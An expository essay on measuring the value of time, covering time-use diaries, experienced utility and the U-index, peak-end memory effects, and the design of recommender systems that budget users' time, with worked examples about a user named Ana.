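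Leisure may not account for all of the time saved. In a 40-hour week, 3.8% is about an hour and a half, while 1.3 percentage points is about half an hour. Some people may have gone home earlier or moved on to other tasks. The survey also relied on people's memory of how long tasks took before they had AI, which is weaker evidence than a diary of the previous day.

Official statistics mostly leave out work done at home. *AI, household time, and productivity* (Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell, 2026) explains that economists separate household production from leisure with the "third-party criterion", which counts an activity as production if someone else could in principle do it for you. Filling in a tax return is production because you could pay someone to do it, while watching a film is leisure because nobody else can enjoy it for you.

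Suppose someone used to pay an accountant \$200 and now does the return himself in an hour with a chatbot. The \$200 of output disappears from the national accounts, and his hour of work never enters them. Coyle and colleagues warn that innovations can seem to lower productivity when they move work into the home. They also note that producing and consuming are often the same act, especially online. When someone enjoys an evening planning a holiday with a chatbot, the criterion counts the evening as production because a travel agent could have done the planning, but it leaves out her enjoyment.

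Iscenko and colleagues tried to put a value on AI's help with household work. They matched about 10 million conversations with Google's AI products to the categories of the American Time Use Survey, and found that the share of American conversations about government services and civic duties was almost twenty times the share of time people spend on them. The conversations don't show how much time anybody saved, so the researchers assumed savings of between 0.5% and 5% of the 17.8 hours a week that Americans spend on productive household tasks. At \$12.02 an hour, those savings are worth between \$15 billion and \$149 billion a year, a tenfold range that comes entirely from the assumption.

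Time diaries may do little to narrow estimates of how much time AI saves. Even a 5% saving is less than eight minutes a day, spread over cooking, shopping, cleaning and other tasks. Coyle and colleagues report that most detailed activities in the American survey changed by around five minutes over the two decades before 2024, so AI's effect would be hard to tell from slow changes that were happening anyway.

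### What an hour in a diary leaves out

A diary entry for an hour of cooking doesn't show whether the meal was good or how much the hour mattered. When OpenAI researchers were choosing tasks for a test of AI assistants, they considered weighting household tasks by the time people spend on them, but decided that time was often a poor guide to value (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026, *LifeVal*). Choosing health insurance takes a few hours a year and can affect a family's finances for much longer.

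They asked Americans instead how much they would have paid for a perfect digital assistant's help with each activity in 2025. The average answers added up to \$1,812 a year for household activities and services and \$13 for eating and drinking. These amounts measure the value of the help, so the \$13 doesn't show how much people value eating. People may care a great deal about dinner and still have no use for an assistant while they eat it.

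Diaries also don't show whether people chose how they spent their time. Americans aged 75 and over averaged 7.4 hours of leisure and sports a day in 2025, compared with 3.9 hours for those aged 35 to 44. Some of the older people were enjoying retirement, while others were watching television because they were ill or had nobody to visit. A model that treated minutes as preferences would rate the older group's liking for leisure as almost twice as strong as the younger group's. Some surveys include questions about how people felt during each activity, which help distinguish pleasant time from dreary time but don't show what else the person could have done.

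The 2025 shutdown sent many federal employees home for up to six weeks. It also stopped the time-use survey, whose diaries could have shown how those employees spent time off they had not chosen.

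## Measuring benefit by how time is lived

A diary can show whether a day went well only if it also records how the person felt. Choices may not reveal this. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, give the example of a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one that works normally and one that gives him an electric shock. Every morning he has forgotten the last shock, so he doesn't mind which one he uses. The toasters therefore have the same decision utility, which is inferred from his choices, but very different experienced utility, which is how using them feels. A preference model that learned only from his choices would rate the toasters as equal, however many choices it observed.

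Kahneman and colleagues offer a theory of how to combine the feelings of each moment into a total. It is meant for cases where someone has already judged that experience is a relevant standard, and they don't claim that experience is all that matters.

### When ratings can be added up

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that continuously recorded how much pleasure a person felt. The area under its curve would be the person's happiness over the period. Kahneman and colleagues identified the assumptions that justify such a sum. They start from a rating $u(t)$ of how good or bad each moment feels, with zero for moments that are neither, and assume that:

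1. Adding a neutral stretch of time to an experience doesn't change its total value.
2. Making any moment feel better never lowers the total.
3. Replacing part of an experience with something of higher total value raises the value of the whole, whatever comes before or after.

They prove that these assumptions hold exactly when the total values of experiences have the same order as

$$\int v(u(t))\,dt$$

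where $v$ never falls as the rating rises, and $v(0)=0$. The function $v$ is necessary because ratings may show only which moments are better, and not by how much. Suppose one evening has an hour rated 6 and an hour rated 2, while another has two hours rated 4.2. If we add the raw ratings, the second evening wins by 8.4 to 8. But if high ratings stand for much stronger feelings, so that $v$ squares each rating, the first evening wins by 40 to about 35. To add raw ratings, we need a further assumption, which is that every point on the scale is worth the same.

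The third assumption is the most demanding. Whether someone would enjoy a strenuous afternoon walk more than reading a book depends on whether she spent the morning playing tennis or sitting at a computer. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the afternoon's ratings will already reflect the morning's effects. That works for a day that is over, but an assistant planning next Saturday has only the ratings of earlier walks, few of which came after tennis.

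The sum also ignores order, so a holiday that starts miserably and ends well counts the same as one that goes the other way. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, sees philosophical problems both with this neutrality about time and with evaluating each part of an experience separately. Someone who wants the good part of a holiday to come last may value that order for its own sake, or she may want better memories, which the theory can include as pleasant moments later.

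### Reconstructing yesterday

Researchers can measure feelings as they happen by prompting people several times a day to record what they are doing and how they feel. This avoids errors of memory, but it is expensive, interrupts people and rarely catches brief or unusual events. *A Survey Method for Characterizing Daily Life Experience* (Kahneman et al., 2004) introduced a cheaper alternative, the Day Reconstruction Method.

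Respondents first divide the previous day into episodes. They give each one a short name and write down roughly when it started and ended. These notes are meant to help them recall the details of the day, and they don't have to hand them in. For each episode, they then report what they were doing, where they were and whom they were with. They also rate 12 feelings, such as "happy", "impatient" and "tired", from 0 (not at all) to 6 (very much). The questionnaire takes 45 to 75 minutes.

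The first study used a convenience sample of 1,018 employed women and focused on the 909 who had worked on the day they described. On average, respondents listed 14 episodes of about an hour each. The table shows some of the results. Positive feeling is the average of "happy", "warm/friendly" and "enjoying myself". An episode with two activities counts under both.

| Activity | Positive feeling | Feeling competent | Hours a day |
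|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate relations | 5.10 | 4.57 | 0.2 |
| Socialising | 4.59 | 4.32 | 2.3 |
| Relaxing | 4.42 | 4.05 | 2.2 |
| Eating | 4.34 | 4.12 | 2.2 |
| Watching television | 4.19 | 3.95 | 2.2 |
| Preparing food | 3.93 | 4.20 | 1.1 |
| Looking after own children | 3.86 | 4.19 | 1.1 |
| Housework | 3.73 | 4.23 | 1.1 |
| Working | 3.62 | 4.45 | 6.9 |
| Commuting | 3.45 | 4.09 | 1.6 |

Childcare ranks surprisingly low. When earlier surveys asked people how much they generally enjoyed various activities, time with their children came top. Kahneman and his co-authors suggest that people answer general questions based on their beliefs about their children, but fill in a diary based on what recently happened. The sample may also have lowered the score, because all 909 women had worked on the day they rated and were often looking after children before or after a shift. Their ratings may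 be a poor guide to how people experience childcare on days off.

The method still relies on memory, though only of the day before. As a check, the researchers compared their results with an earlier study that prompted people for ratings during the day. In both studies, tiredness fell during the morning and rose later. Most people would expect it to rise steadily, so the respondents probably weren't guessing. But the two studies covered different people, so the comparison supports the averages better than any individual's ratings.

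The circumstances of an activity can matter as much as the activity itself. Women whose jobs put them under constant time pressure rated their enjoyment of work at 2.88, compared with 3.96 for those without it. That gap is about as large as the one between commuting and shopping with a partner. An assistant that sees only "work" in a calendar would miss this difference.

### Counting unpleasant time

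Ratings are hard to compare between people, because one person's 4 may be another's 6. Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2007), in *National Time Accounting*, designed the U-index to reduce this problem. It is the share of time that people spend in an unpleasant state, meaning that their strongest feeling is a negative one. If $h_i$ is the length of episode $i$, and $b_i$ is 1 when the episode is unpleasant and 0 otherwise, then

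$$U = \frac{\sum_i h_i b_i}{\sum_i h_i}$$

Someone who is awake for 16 hours and feels more stressed than happy for four of them has a U-index of 25%. The result is the same whether she rates her stress at 6 and her happiness at 5, or uses 2 and 1 for the same feelings, because she only has to judge which feeling is stronger.

The economist William Nordhaus objected that feelings have no common zero or unit, so nobody can build a meaningful social statistic from them. Krueger, Kahneman and colleagues (2009), in *Rejoinder*, reply that hospitals already use patients' pain ratings to guide treatment, that reported feelings correlate with physical measurements, and that ordinary choice theory assumes people can compare how much they would like different options. Their reply is convincing for comparisons that one person makes at one moment, which are mostly what an assistant serving one user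 needs. However, the U-index ignores intensity, so it gives an hour of mild boredom the same weight as an hour of severe pain if each is the strongest feeling at the time.

National time accounting combines such measures with diaries to track how well a whole population spends its time. Krueger and colleagues surveyed about 4,000 Americans and applied each activity's U-index to diaries going back to 1965. *Thoughts on "National Time Accounting"* (Hurst, 2009) reports that the unpleasant share of men's time fell from 20.9% to 19.6% between 1965 and 2003, and that women's fell from 19.4% to 19.2%. Men moved hours from paid work to television, which had a clearly lower U-index. Women moved hours from housework such as cooking to television, which people found about as unpleasant as cooking.

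### Moving an hour

Researchers call the enjoyment of doing something, apart from its result, a process benefit. For example, someone may enjoy painting her house whether or not she likes the finished colour. If we can treat each episode's process benefit separately, Krueger and colleagues show that a person's total well-being is

$$U = \sum_i t_i \bar v_i$$

Here $U$ is well-being, not the U-index, $t_i$ is the length of episode $i$ and $\bar v_i$ is its average rating. The formula doesn't require prices or incomes, and it works even if people use their time badly. An assistant could therefore multiply Ana's hours by her ratings and look for a schedule with a higher total. If her ratings match the table, moving an hour from housework to socialising adds 4.59 − 3.73 = 0.86 points.

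This advice soon goes wrong, because the highest total would come from giving every free hour to intimate relations. If sleep counts as zero, the assistant should also wake Ana at four in the morning to watch television, since every waking hour adds to the total. She would be more tired the next day. In the 2004 study, women who usually slept six hours or less were more tired at every hour than those who slept seven or more.

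The main error is using average ratings when the assistant needs to know what one more hour would be worth. Suppose Ana rates her first hour with friends at 5.8, her second at 4.8 and her third at 3.2, an average of 4.6. A fourth would be worth only 2.4, because everyone is tired by then. She also watches two hours of television, which she rates at 4.6 and 3.8, an average of 4.2. If she swapped her second hour of television for a fourth hour with friends, she would give up 3.8 points for 2.4, a loss of 1.4. Comparing the averages would instead give a gain of 0.4.

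Someone who divides her free time well stops each activity when another hour of it would be worth less than an hour of something else. Her average enjoyment per hour can then differ widely between activities without giving her any reason to change. To learn how Ana's enjoyment changes as an evening goes on, the assistant could suggest finishing at nine on some evenings and at ten on others, chosen at random. This would be fairer than comparing evenings whose length she chose herself, because people stay longer when an evening is going well, which would make the long ones look too good.

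Moving hours from one activity to another also changes what gets produced. If Ana sees friends instead of doing the housework, somebody still has to do the housework. Krueger and colleagues allow the food a person has cooked to affect how much she enjoys eating it, but an average rating for dinner doesn't show how much of that enjoyment came from the hour spent cooking. The assistant therefore still needs to know the household technology, meaning how time and goods combine to produce things like meals.

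### Ratings from people who chose to be there

People mostly rate activities they have chosen, and they tend to choose what they enjoy. Hurst illustrates this problem with three imaginary people. Each number is how unpleasant a person would find an activity, and the activities that person actually does are in bold.

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | True average | Measured average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
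| Preparing food | **8** | 17 | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| Walking | 18 | **8** | 16 | 14 | 8 |
| Television | **9** | **10** | **8** | 9 | 9 |

Television is the least unpleasant activity for the group as a whole, but it looks the worst in the measured averages because only people who like cooking and walking rate those activities. An assistant that relied on these averages might send Person 3 for a walk and double the unpleasantness of the hour.

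Cheerful people may also do different things from gloomy ones. In the American data, the U-index was 18.1 for television and 7.4 for sports and exercise, a gap of 10.7 percentage points. When Krueger and colleagues compared activities only within the same person, the gap shrank to 3.8 points. Most of the apparent advantage of exercise therefore came from who was exercising. Hurst adds that people often watch television at the end of the day, when they are tired anyway.

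An assistant that uses only Ana's own diary doesn't have to compare cheerful people with gloomy ones. But it has no ratings for activities she never does, where advice might help her most. Asking her to guess how she would rate them would bring back the prediction errors that diaries are supposed to avoid.

Hurst also notes that Americans watched television for 16.4 hours a week and listened to music for only 0.2, although the U-index for music was zero. Hurst argues that either people keep making the same mistake or the index misses something they want. The diaries exaggerate this contrast, because they record only the main activity and people often play music while doing something else. But Hurst's other examples don't depend on the diaries. People pay to see films they know will make them sad, and Hurst watched the Miami Dolphins every week through a season in which they lost 15 of 16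 games. A system that minimised unpleasant feelings would recommend neither. Krueger and colleagues say they wouldn't expect governments to minimise the U-index, and they offer it as a way to find problems worth investigating.

### What people remember of an experience

If an assistant asks about a film the next morning, it measures remembered utility, which can differ greatly from the sum of how each moment felt. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched 16 short film clips and moved a knob to show how they felt. Each clip had a version of about 45 seconds and another of about two minutes. People's later ratings closely followed the average of how they felt at the most intense moment and at the end. After controlling for this "peak-end" average, the researchers found almost no correlation between a clip's length and its rating, which they call duration neglect.

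The same thing happened with hospital patients who reported their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel. The procedures averaged 23 minutes and varied widely in length, but the correlation between length and the patients' later ratings was only 0.03.

Memory can also lead people to choose more pain. In another experiment, people held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In a second trial, they did the same with the other hand and then kept it there for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one and some extra. But when asked which trial they would rather repeat, 69% of the 32 participants picked the longer one. Of the 21 whose discomfort clearly eased towards the end, 17 picked it.

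On a pain scale from 0 to 14, that group averaged 8.5 after 60 seconds and 4.4 after 90. If 8.5 was also their worst moment, the peak-end rule gives the short trial a score of 8.5 and the long one about 6.5. Most of the participants could still correctly say how long each trial had lasted.

Kahneman and colleagues acknowledge that these episodes were short, that people were passive in them, and that none mixed pleasant and unpleasant moments. Results from cold-water experiments may not apply to a two-week holiday. But they are a reason to be cautious about star ratings, which people usually give after a film is over. If duration neglect applies to whole films, someone who was bored for two hours of a three-hour film could still give it five stars because the ending was wonderful.

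Memories also affect what people do next. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place about a minute longer for half of them, which was uncomfortable but often less painful than what came before. Those patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the others did. The researchers hoped this would make people more willing to return if they needed another examination, which could make the extra minute worth it.

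### Pleasant hours and worthwhile hours

The economist George Loewenstein objected to national time accounting, arguing that moment-to-moment feelings leave out much of what makes life worthwhile. Krueger and colleagues accept that their accounts omit meaning and fulfilment, and suggest that diaries could also record whether people thought their time was meaningful or wasted.

The psychologists Mathew White and Paul Dolan found that activities rank differently by pleasure than by reward. The American Time Use Survey introduced a well-being module in 2010 that asks about more than happiness. Respondents describe how they felt during three randomly chosen activities from their diary, excluding sleep and grooming. Pew Research Center's *Parents' Time with Kids More Rewarding Than Paid Work* reports that parents found time with their children more rewarding and more exhausting than their jobs.

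Even the 2004 study contains a hint of this. Work ranked second to last of the 16 activities for positive feeling but tied for third for feeling competent. Television ranked in the top half for positive feeling but second to last for feeling competent.

An assistant could combine pleasure and reward in one score, but someone has to choose the weights, because diary ratings don't determine them. Suppose a father rates an hour with his children at 3.9 for pleasure and 5.5 for reward, and an hour of television at 4.2 and 3. Time with his children scores higher unless pleasure gets more than about 89% of the weight, so almost any weighting gives the same advice. If he rated the reward of time with his children at only 3.5, television would score higher once pleasure got more than about 63%.

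### Following the choice or the experience

People sometimes choose what they expect to make them less happy. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave 2,699 people imaginary decisions and asked what they would choose, what they expected to make them happier, or both. One decision was between a job that paid \$80,000 and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and one that paid \$140,000 but allowed only six. Over 240 working nights, the second job pays an extra \$60,000 for 360 lost hours of sleep, or about \$167 an hour before tax. Lyft's customers valued waiting time at only \$19 an hour, so a calculation based on a single value of time would favour the second job. In the 2004 diaries, however, good sleep had a much stronger correlation with women's feelings during the day than household income did, which favours the first job.

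On average, people chose the option they expected to make them happier 83% of the time. They were systematically more likely to choose the option with more money than to say it would make them happier. A sense of purpose, control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status also helped to explain their choices, but expected happiness was by far the best single predictor.

These choices were hypothetical, and the questions mostly concerned happiness with life in general rather than feelings from hour to hour. Benjamin and his co-authors later studied a real decision, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index*. They surveyed students from 23 American medical schools who had just ranked the hospitals where they hoped to train. The students' rankings matched their expected happiness about 70% to 80% of the time. Some had put prestige first, or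 a location that suited their spouse.

The best reason for an assistant to follow such choices is that people care about things other than how their own time feels. A student who accepts three harder years so that her husband can keep his job hasn't miscalculated, and an assistant that overruled her would replace her aims with its designers' theory of well-being. Kahneman later moved towards this view, saying in 2018 that people want to be satisfied with themselves and their lives, which leads to very different choices from maximising happiness.

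The best reason to follow experience is that many choices don't express any such aim. The people who chose the longer cold-water trial weren't trying to suffer for longer, and they took their hands out as soon as they could. Kahneman and colleagues conclude that we can't justify leaving people alone by claiming that they generally know what is good for them. They think the value of freedom and the danger of abuse are better reasons to resist interference.

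One way to tell whether a choice is a mistake or a priority is to show people the comparison. When the researchers described short and long trials side by side, almost everyone picked the one with less pain. The medical students had already thought about their happiness and still didn't rank the hospitals by it alone. Before Ana plans another late night, an assistant could show her how she rated the last ten, then help with whatever she decides.

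## Recommenders that budget the user's time

To plan Ana's next evening, a recommender needs information about how much time she has and how much each suggestion would take. Several existing designs budget time, but for different things, and not all of them are meant to save it.

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced SlateQ, a method developed by Google and YouTube researchers for choosing slates, or short lists of items shown together. SlateQ estimates how much engagement each item would lead to over the whole session, then picks the slate with the highest expected total. The researchers first tried it on simulated users who start each session with 200 units of time. Reading or watching a document uses 4 units, rejecting a whole slate uses 0.5, and the session ends when the time runs out.

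However, good documents give back some of the time they take. A document of quality $S$ uses about $4 - 1.06S$ units on net, so one of quality 3 uses 0.8 units and one of quality −3 uses 7.2. A user could get through about 240 documents of quality 3 or 28 of quality −3. This is a reasonable way to model patience but not available time, since good films don't make Ana's evening longer.

SlateQ is designed to extend its simulated users' time budgets. Its best version produced 5% more engagement than a system that considered only the user's immediate response, partly by recommending better documents, which refunded some of the budget and so made sessions longer. In a three-week live test on YouTube, a version of the method also increased the time people spent per session.

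### Fitting suggestions into half an hour

Netflix TechBlog's *Reinforcement Learning for Budget Constrained Recommendations* (2022) starts from the fact that choosing what to watch takes time too. A subscriber may recognise *Stranger Things* at once but need to watch a trailer for an unfamiliar show, and she may give up before finding anything. A recommender should therefore weigh how relevant a show is against how long it takes to assess. It also has to estimate how much time she is willing to spend choosing, which it can't observe directly.

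Chakrabarty and Pal (2025), in *Time-Constrained Recommendations*, apply the same idea to online shopping and compare it to the knapsack problem, in which a hiker chooses the most valuable set of things that a bag can carry. For a recommender, the bag is the user's time:

$$\max_S \sum_{i \in S} \beta_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i \in S} c_i \le u$$

Here $S$ is the set of recommended items, $\beta_i$ is the value of item $i$, $c_i$ is the time it takes and $u$ is the time available.

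Suppose Ana has 30 minutes before she goes out. She could watch a half-hour documentary worth 10 to her, or three ten-minute films worth 6, 5 and 4. A recommender that ranks by relevance picks the documentary, which gives her 10. One that ranks by value per minute picks the three short films, which give her 15 in total.

Ranking by value per minute can also leave the user with much less value than she could have had. Suppose Ana has 30 minutes, and the options are a ten-minute sketch worth 7 and a half-hour episode worth 18. The sketch has the higher value per minute, 0.7 against 0.6, so the recommender picks it first and the episode no longer fits. Ana gets 7 instead of 18, and the recommender has nothing to offer for the other 20 minutes.

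A computer can avoid this mistake by working out the best total for every possible amount of time, adding one item at a time:

$$B_i(t) = \max\{\,B_{i-1}(t),\; v_i + B_{i-1}(t - c_i)\,\}$$

$B_i(t)$ is the best total value from the first $i$ items in $t$ minutes, and $v_i$ is the value of item $i$. The first option leaves item $i$ out. The second includes it, if it fits, and fills the remaining time as well as possible. For Ana's 30 minutes, the sketch gives 7 and the episode gives 18, so the episode is chosen. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) notes that the number of steps grows with the number of items times the size of the budget. A thousand videos and 30 minutes need about 30,000 steps, which is trivial for a computer.

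Getting the numbers for the formula is harder. Chakrabarty and Pal ran a simulation using relevance scores from a model trained on 8,000 shopping interactions by 150 Alibaba users, with clicks as the reward. The data didn't show how long each product took to assess, so they drew the times at random from between 0 and 100, regardless of the product.

The recommender learns by trial and error to choose items one at a time, taking into account how much time remains. Most of the changes in click rate from planning further ahead were statistically insignificant, but a far-sighted version did significantly better than a short-sighted one at small and medium time budgets, where a time limit should matter most. However, the formula for the remaining time subtracts time only when the user clicks, so assessing a product and rejecting it uses none of the budget. The time spent on rejected products is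 one of the main things a time-constrained recommender should count.

Chakrabarty and Pal also budget only the time a user spends choosing, so a famous three-hour film can use almost none of the budget. For Ana's evening, a designer would need to replace assessment time with running time, and clicks with a better measure of value. A click on a ten-minute clip counts the same as a click on a three-hour film, so ranking by clicks per minute would nearly always favour the clip.

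The knapsack formula also assigns no value to leftover time. If Ana would enjoy ten minutes on the balcony as much as a film worth 4.5, she should skip the third short film, which is worth 4, and raise her total from 15 to 15.5. A recommender can't find this schedule unless it has information about what else she could do with her time.

### How adding content can reduce use

McFadden's theory of media use includes the other things people could be doing. McFadden assumes that people compare how quickly each activity provides utility. If a piece of content is worth $c$ and takes time $\rho$, its rate is

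$$q = \frac{c}{\rho}$$

An article worth 12 that takes four minutes has a rate of 3 per minute, while a video worth 20 that takes ten minutes has a rate of 2. People go first to the source that they expect, from past experience, to have the highest rate. They stop when something other than media offers a higher rate.

Suppose Ana's feed has 20 one-minute posts, each worth 7. Her best alternative becomes more attractive as bedtime approaches, and after $t$ minutes it is worth $t/4$ a minute. If the posts are worth $q$ on average, she is willing to scroll for $4q$ minutes. The table shows what happens when the platform mixes in posts worth only 1.

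| Posts in the feed | Average value | Minutes she is willing to spend | Minutes she spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 good | 7 | 28 | 20 |
| 20 good, 4 weak | 6 | 24 | 24 |
| 20 good, 20 weak | 4 | 16 | 16 |

A user shown 20 good posts runs out of content before she wants to stop, but if 20 weak posts are added, the feed becomes dull and she leaves early. She uses the feed most at a point in between, where the number of posts matches the time she is willing to stay. McFadden's algorithm looks for this point by adding content in order of preference and checking how each addition affects the user's willingness to stay. It therefore chooses how many posts to show as well as which ones, whereas many recommenders fill a list of fixed size.

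In the example, this point isn't best for Ana, although McFadden argues that it is best for both the user and the platform. The four weak posts give her 4 points in total, but she could have got about 22 by spending those four minutes on something else. She stays because the feed is still good on average and she can't tell which posts will be weak. The longest session leaves her worse off than the 20 good posts alone, even though, in the model, she compares her options sensibly.

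McFadden describes cases where the user's power to leave fails to protect her. Someone with little else to do may give a source nearly all her free time even when its rate is low. Adding poor content then hardly reduces her use, so the platform has little reason not to add it. The same problem can arise if a producer pays for placement and every rival platform allows it. McFadden offers no data on how common these cases are. But the most obvious examples are people who are ill, isolated or out of work, so a recommender that relied on users leaving would protect them least.

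### Outings that are worth the journey

The designs above mostly recommend things that people can abandon in seconds. If Ana drives across town to a disappointing restaurant, she has already spent the time and petrol, and she still has to drive home. Uğurel and Yabe's *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* therefore judges an outing by its net utility:

$$U_{ik} = V_{ik} - C_{ik} + \epsilon_{ik}$$

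For person $i$ and activity $k$, $V_{ik}$ is the benefit of the activity, $C_{ik}$ is the cost of the journey in time and money, and $\epsilon_{ik}$ covers everything the model leaves out. The system estimates the benefit from ratings, popularity and the user's past feedback. It raises its estimate of her value of time by 5% if she dislikes a distant place that seemed to match her tastes, and lowers it by 3% if she enjoys a long trip. These adjustments could easily be wrong, since she may have disliked the place because it was noisy.

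Before recommending anything, the system applies one of two filters. The first keeps an outing only if its net utility has a high enough probability of being at least zero. The system estimates this probability as $\Phi((\hat V - \hat C)/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty, and the hats mark estimates. The second keeps an outing only if its expected regret is small. Regret is the net utility of the best available option minus that of the recommended one.

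Suppose the system is considering three restaurants for Ana, with an uncertainty of 0.4 about each:

| | Benefit | Travel cost | Net utility | Chance of being worth it | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Across town | 0.9 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 23% | 0.7 |
| In the centre | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 69% | 0.2 |
| Round the corner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 84% | 0 |

A recommender that ranks by benefit sends her to the restaurant across town. The probability filter with a threshold of 60% removes that restaurant, and the system recommends the one in the centre because it ranks the remaining options by benefit. The regret filter with a tolerance of 0.1 leaves only the restaurant round the corner.

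If nothing passes the filter, the system abstains and leaves Ana to choose for herself. Uğurel and Yabe show why the filter should be neither very loose nor very strict. Suppose her own choices are worth 0.05 on average and unfiltered suggestions 0.09. A moderate filter allows a suggestion 60% of the time, and those suggestions average 0.35. A strict one allows a suggestion only 20% of the time, with an average of 0.6. Overall, the moderate filter gives her

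$$0.6 \times 0.35 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.23$$

while the strict one gives her $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.16$. The argument assumes that unfiltered suggestions are better on average than her own choices. If they are worse and no filter can fix this, the system should always abstain.

### A simulated city

Uğurel and Yabe tested the filters on 250 simulated people, or agents, in a city laid out as a grid. The agents drive to work, then choose one of seven kinds of leisure, such as a café, a museum or live music. Some look for the best option, while others repeat what they did last time or take the first option that seems good enough. Agents who trust platforms more accept suggestions more often. The recommenders imitate services such as Google Maps and learn from feedback for 59 days. The figures below are from day 60, averaged over five runs.

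| | Mean net utility | Outings with negative utility | Agents worse off than without recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.052 | 41.5% | – |
| Standard recommender | 0.089 | 36.7% | 39.7% |
| Probability filter, 30% threshold | 0.214 | 25.6% | 31.4% |
| Probability filter, 60% threshold | 0.231 | 24.8% | 32.2% |
| Regret filter | 0.242 | 22.8% | 31.3% |
| Perfect knowledge of tastes | 0.377 | 17.6% | 27.8% |

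The standard recommender made almost as many agents worse off as better off (43.8%). Its small advantage over no recommendations could easily be chance, since its mean utility varied by more than that between runs. The filters' advantage over the standard recommender is much larger, but the differences between the filters are too small to show which is best.

The paper's text reports larger gains from the filters than its tables show. It says the filters close about two-thirds of the gap between the standard recommender and perfect knowledge, but the regret filter raises mean utility by 0.153 out of a possible 0.288, which is 53%. It also says the share of agents harmed falls by roughly 30%, but the drop from 39.7% to 31.3% is 21%. However, even perfect knowledge of tastes left 27.8% of agents worse off, partly because of traffic, so the regret filter removed about 70% of the harm that better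 knowledge of tastes could have prevented.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from abstaining. The system made no suggestion on 45% of occasions with the regret filter, but also on 33% without it. The system estimates regret by comparing each option with the best one on its own list. That best option has zero regret by definition, so it should always pass the filter. The filter may have helped mostly by replacing bad suggestions with better ones.

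The best regret filter was lenient. Its tolerance was the 95th percentile of the regret that the standard recommender produced, so it removed only the worst suggestions. Tolerances between the 50th and 70th percentiles did worse because they removed too many good ones. The 30% probability filter was lenient too, since it allows outings that are more likely than not to be a waste of time. A designer who wants to avoid most of the harm may therefore need only rough estimates of what an hour is worth, good enough to rule out suggestions like the drive across town.

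Uğurel and Yabe also changed 35 settings one at a time, and in 34 cases both filters still beat the standard recommender. In the other case, they doubled the system's uncertainty about users, and the regret filter's mean utility fell to 0.065, below the standard recommender's 0.083, while the 30% probability filter's stayed at 0.228. Since a system is most uncertain about new users, the probability filter looks safer for them.

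A simulation like this can run the same agent's day with and without a suggestion, which nobody can do with a real person. It can also change one feature and hold everything else fixed. *Multiversal Simulacra* (2021) recommends simulation because real systems usually differ in too many ways at once. If people are like the agents, the simulation is therefore good evidence about how the filters work.

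The filters estimate benefit minus travel cost, which is also how the simulation defines an agent's welfare, and all 35 changes to the simulation kept that definition. A system that tries to maximise a quantity should beat one that mostly ignores it, so the results mainly show that the system can learn the quantity well enough from feedback. They are not evidence that people are like the simulated agents. The filters and the simulation both count a drive that Ana enjoys as a loss, so no run of the simulation could reveal that mistake. *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?* (2020) warns against treating success in simulation as a "carte blanche" for claims about real-world performance.

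### Holding back with real users

Uğurel and Yabe used simulation partly because withholding recommendations at random from many people raises ethical and commercial concerns. But companies already withhold notifications, which are one kind of recommendation.

Slides from Netflix about its messaging system describe a rule that resembles the regret filter. The system estimates how satisfied a member would be with and without a message, and sends it only if the difference is large enough. Meta's *Machine learning helps Instagram improve notifications* (2022) describes a similar change to Instagram's older system, which predicted whether someone would click on a notification. Very active users often click, but they would probably have found the story anyway, so Meta saw an opportunity to send them fewer notifications. A high chance of a click doesn't show that a suggestion helped, so a system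 also needs to estimate what the person would have done without it.

The best field evidence for showing users less comes from Facebook. Analytics at Meta's *Notifications* (2023) describes an experiment in which some users received only a few notifications for a year. Their use of Facebook dropped at first, then slowly recovered, and by the end of the year they were more satisfied and using Facebook more. McFadden's model predicts this pattern if people gradually learn that a source has become more worth their attention. If the trial had ended after a few weeks, Facebook could have concluded that sending fewer notifications reduces use.

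More use benefits Facebook but not necessarily its users. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, ran a randomised experiment in which people deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. They watched more television alone and spent more time with family and friends. Their subjective well-being rose, and they used Facebook much less afterwards. If people always stopped scrolling when something else became more worthwhile, as McFadden assumes, losing access should have left them no better off. A recommender therefore can't treat a user's usual behaviour as proof of how much time she would be glad to have spent.

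Telling people to stop can also backfire. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign on a large short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform gave a higher ranking to videos of celebrities encouraging viewers to rest. Users in the campaign spent 14.75% more time on the platform late at night, and 2.18% more overall, than a randomly chosen control group. Their use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended.

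Luo and colleagues argue that the platform had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked, and that when those users watched the sleep reminders, the recommender learned to show them more celebrities. The randomised comparison is strong evidence that the campaign increased use, but their explanation for the increase relies on less direct evidence, such as changes in what the platform recommended afterwards. The platform added a bedtime message without changing what its recommender was optimised for. If it had stopped suggesting videos at two in the morning instead, the recommender would have had no new clicks to learn from.

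## Why minutes spent are a poor measure of value

The length of a session doesn't show whether the person benefited from it. Minutes watched would count that bedtime campaign as good for viewers, since they chose to spend more of the night on the platform. But an hour on a service always takes time a person could have spent on something else, and it may also benefit her if watching is what she wanted to do. Three people might each spend 90 minutes on a recipe site, one because she enjoys reading about food, one because he can't find out how long to roast a chicken, and one because she keeps clicking although she meant to go to bed an hour ago.

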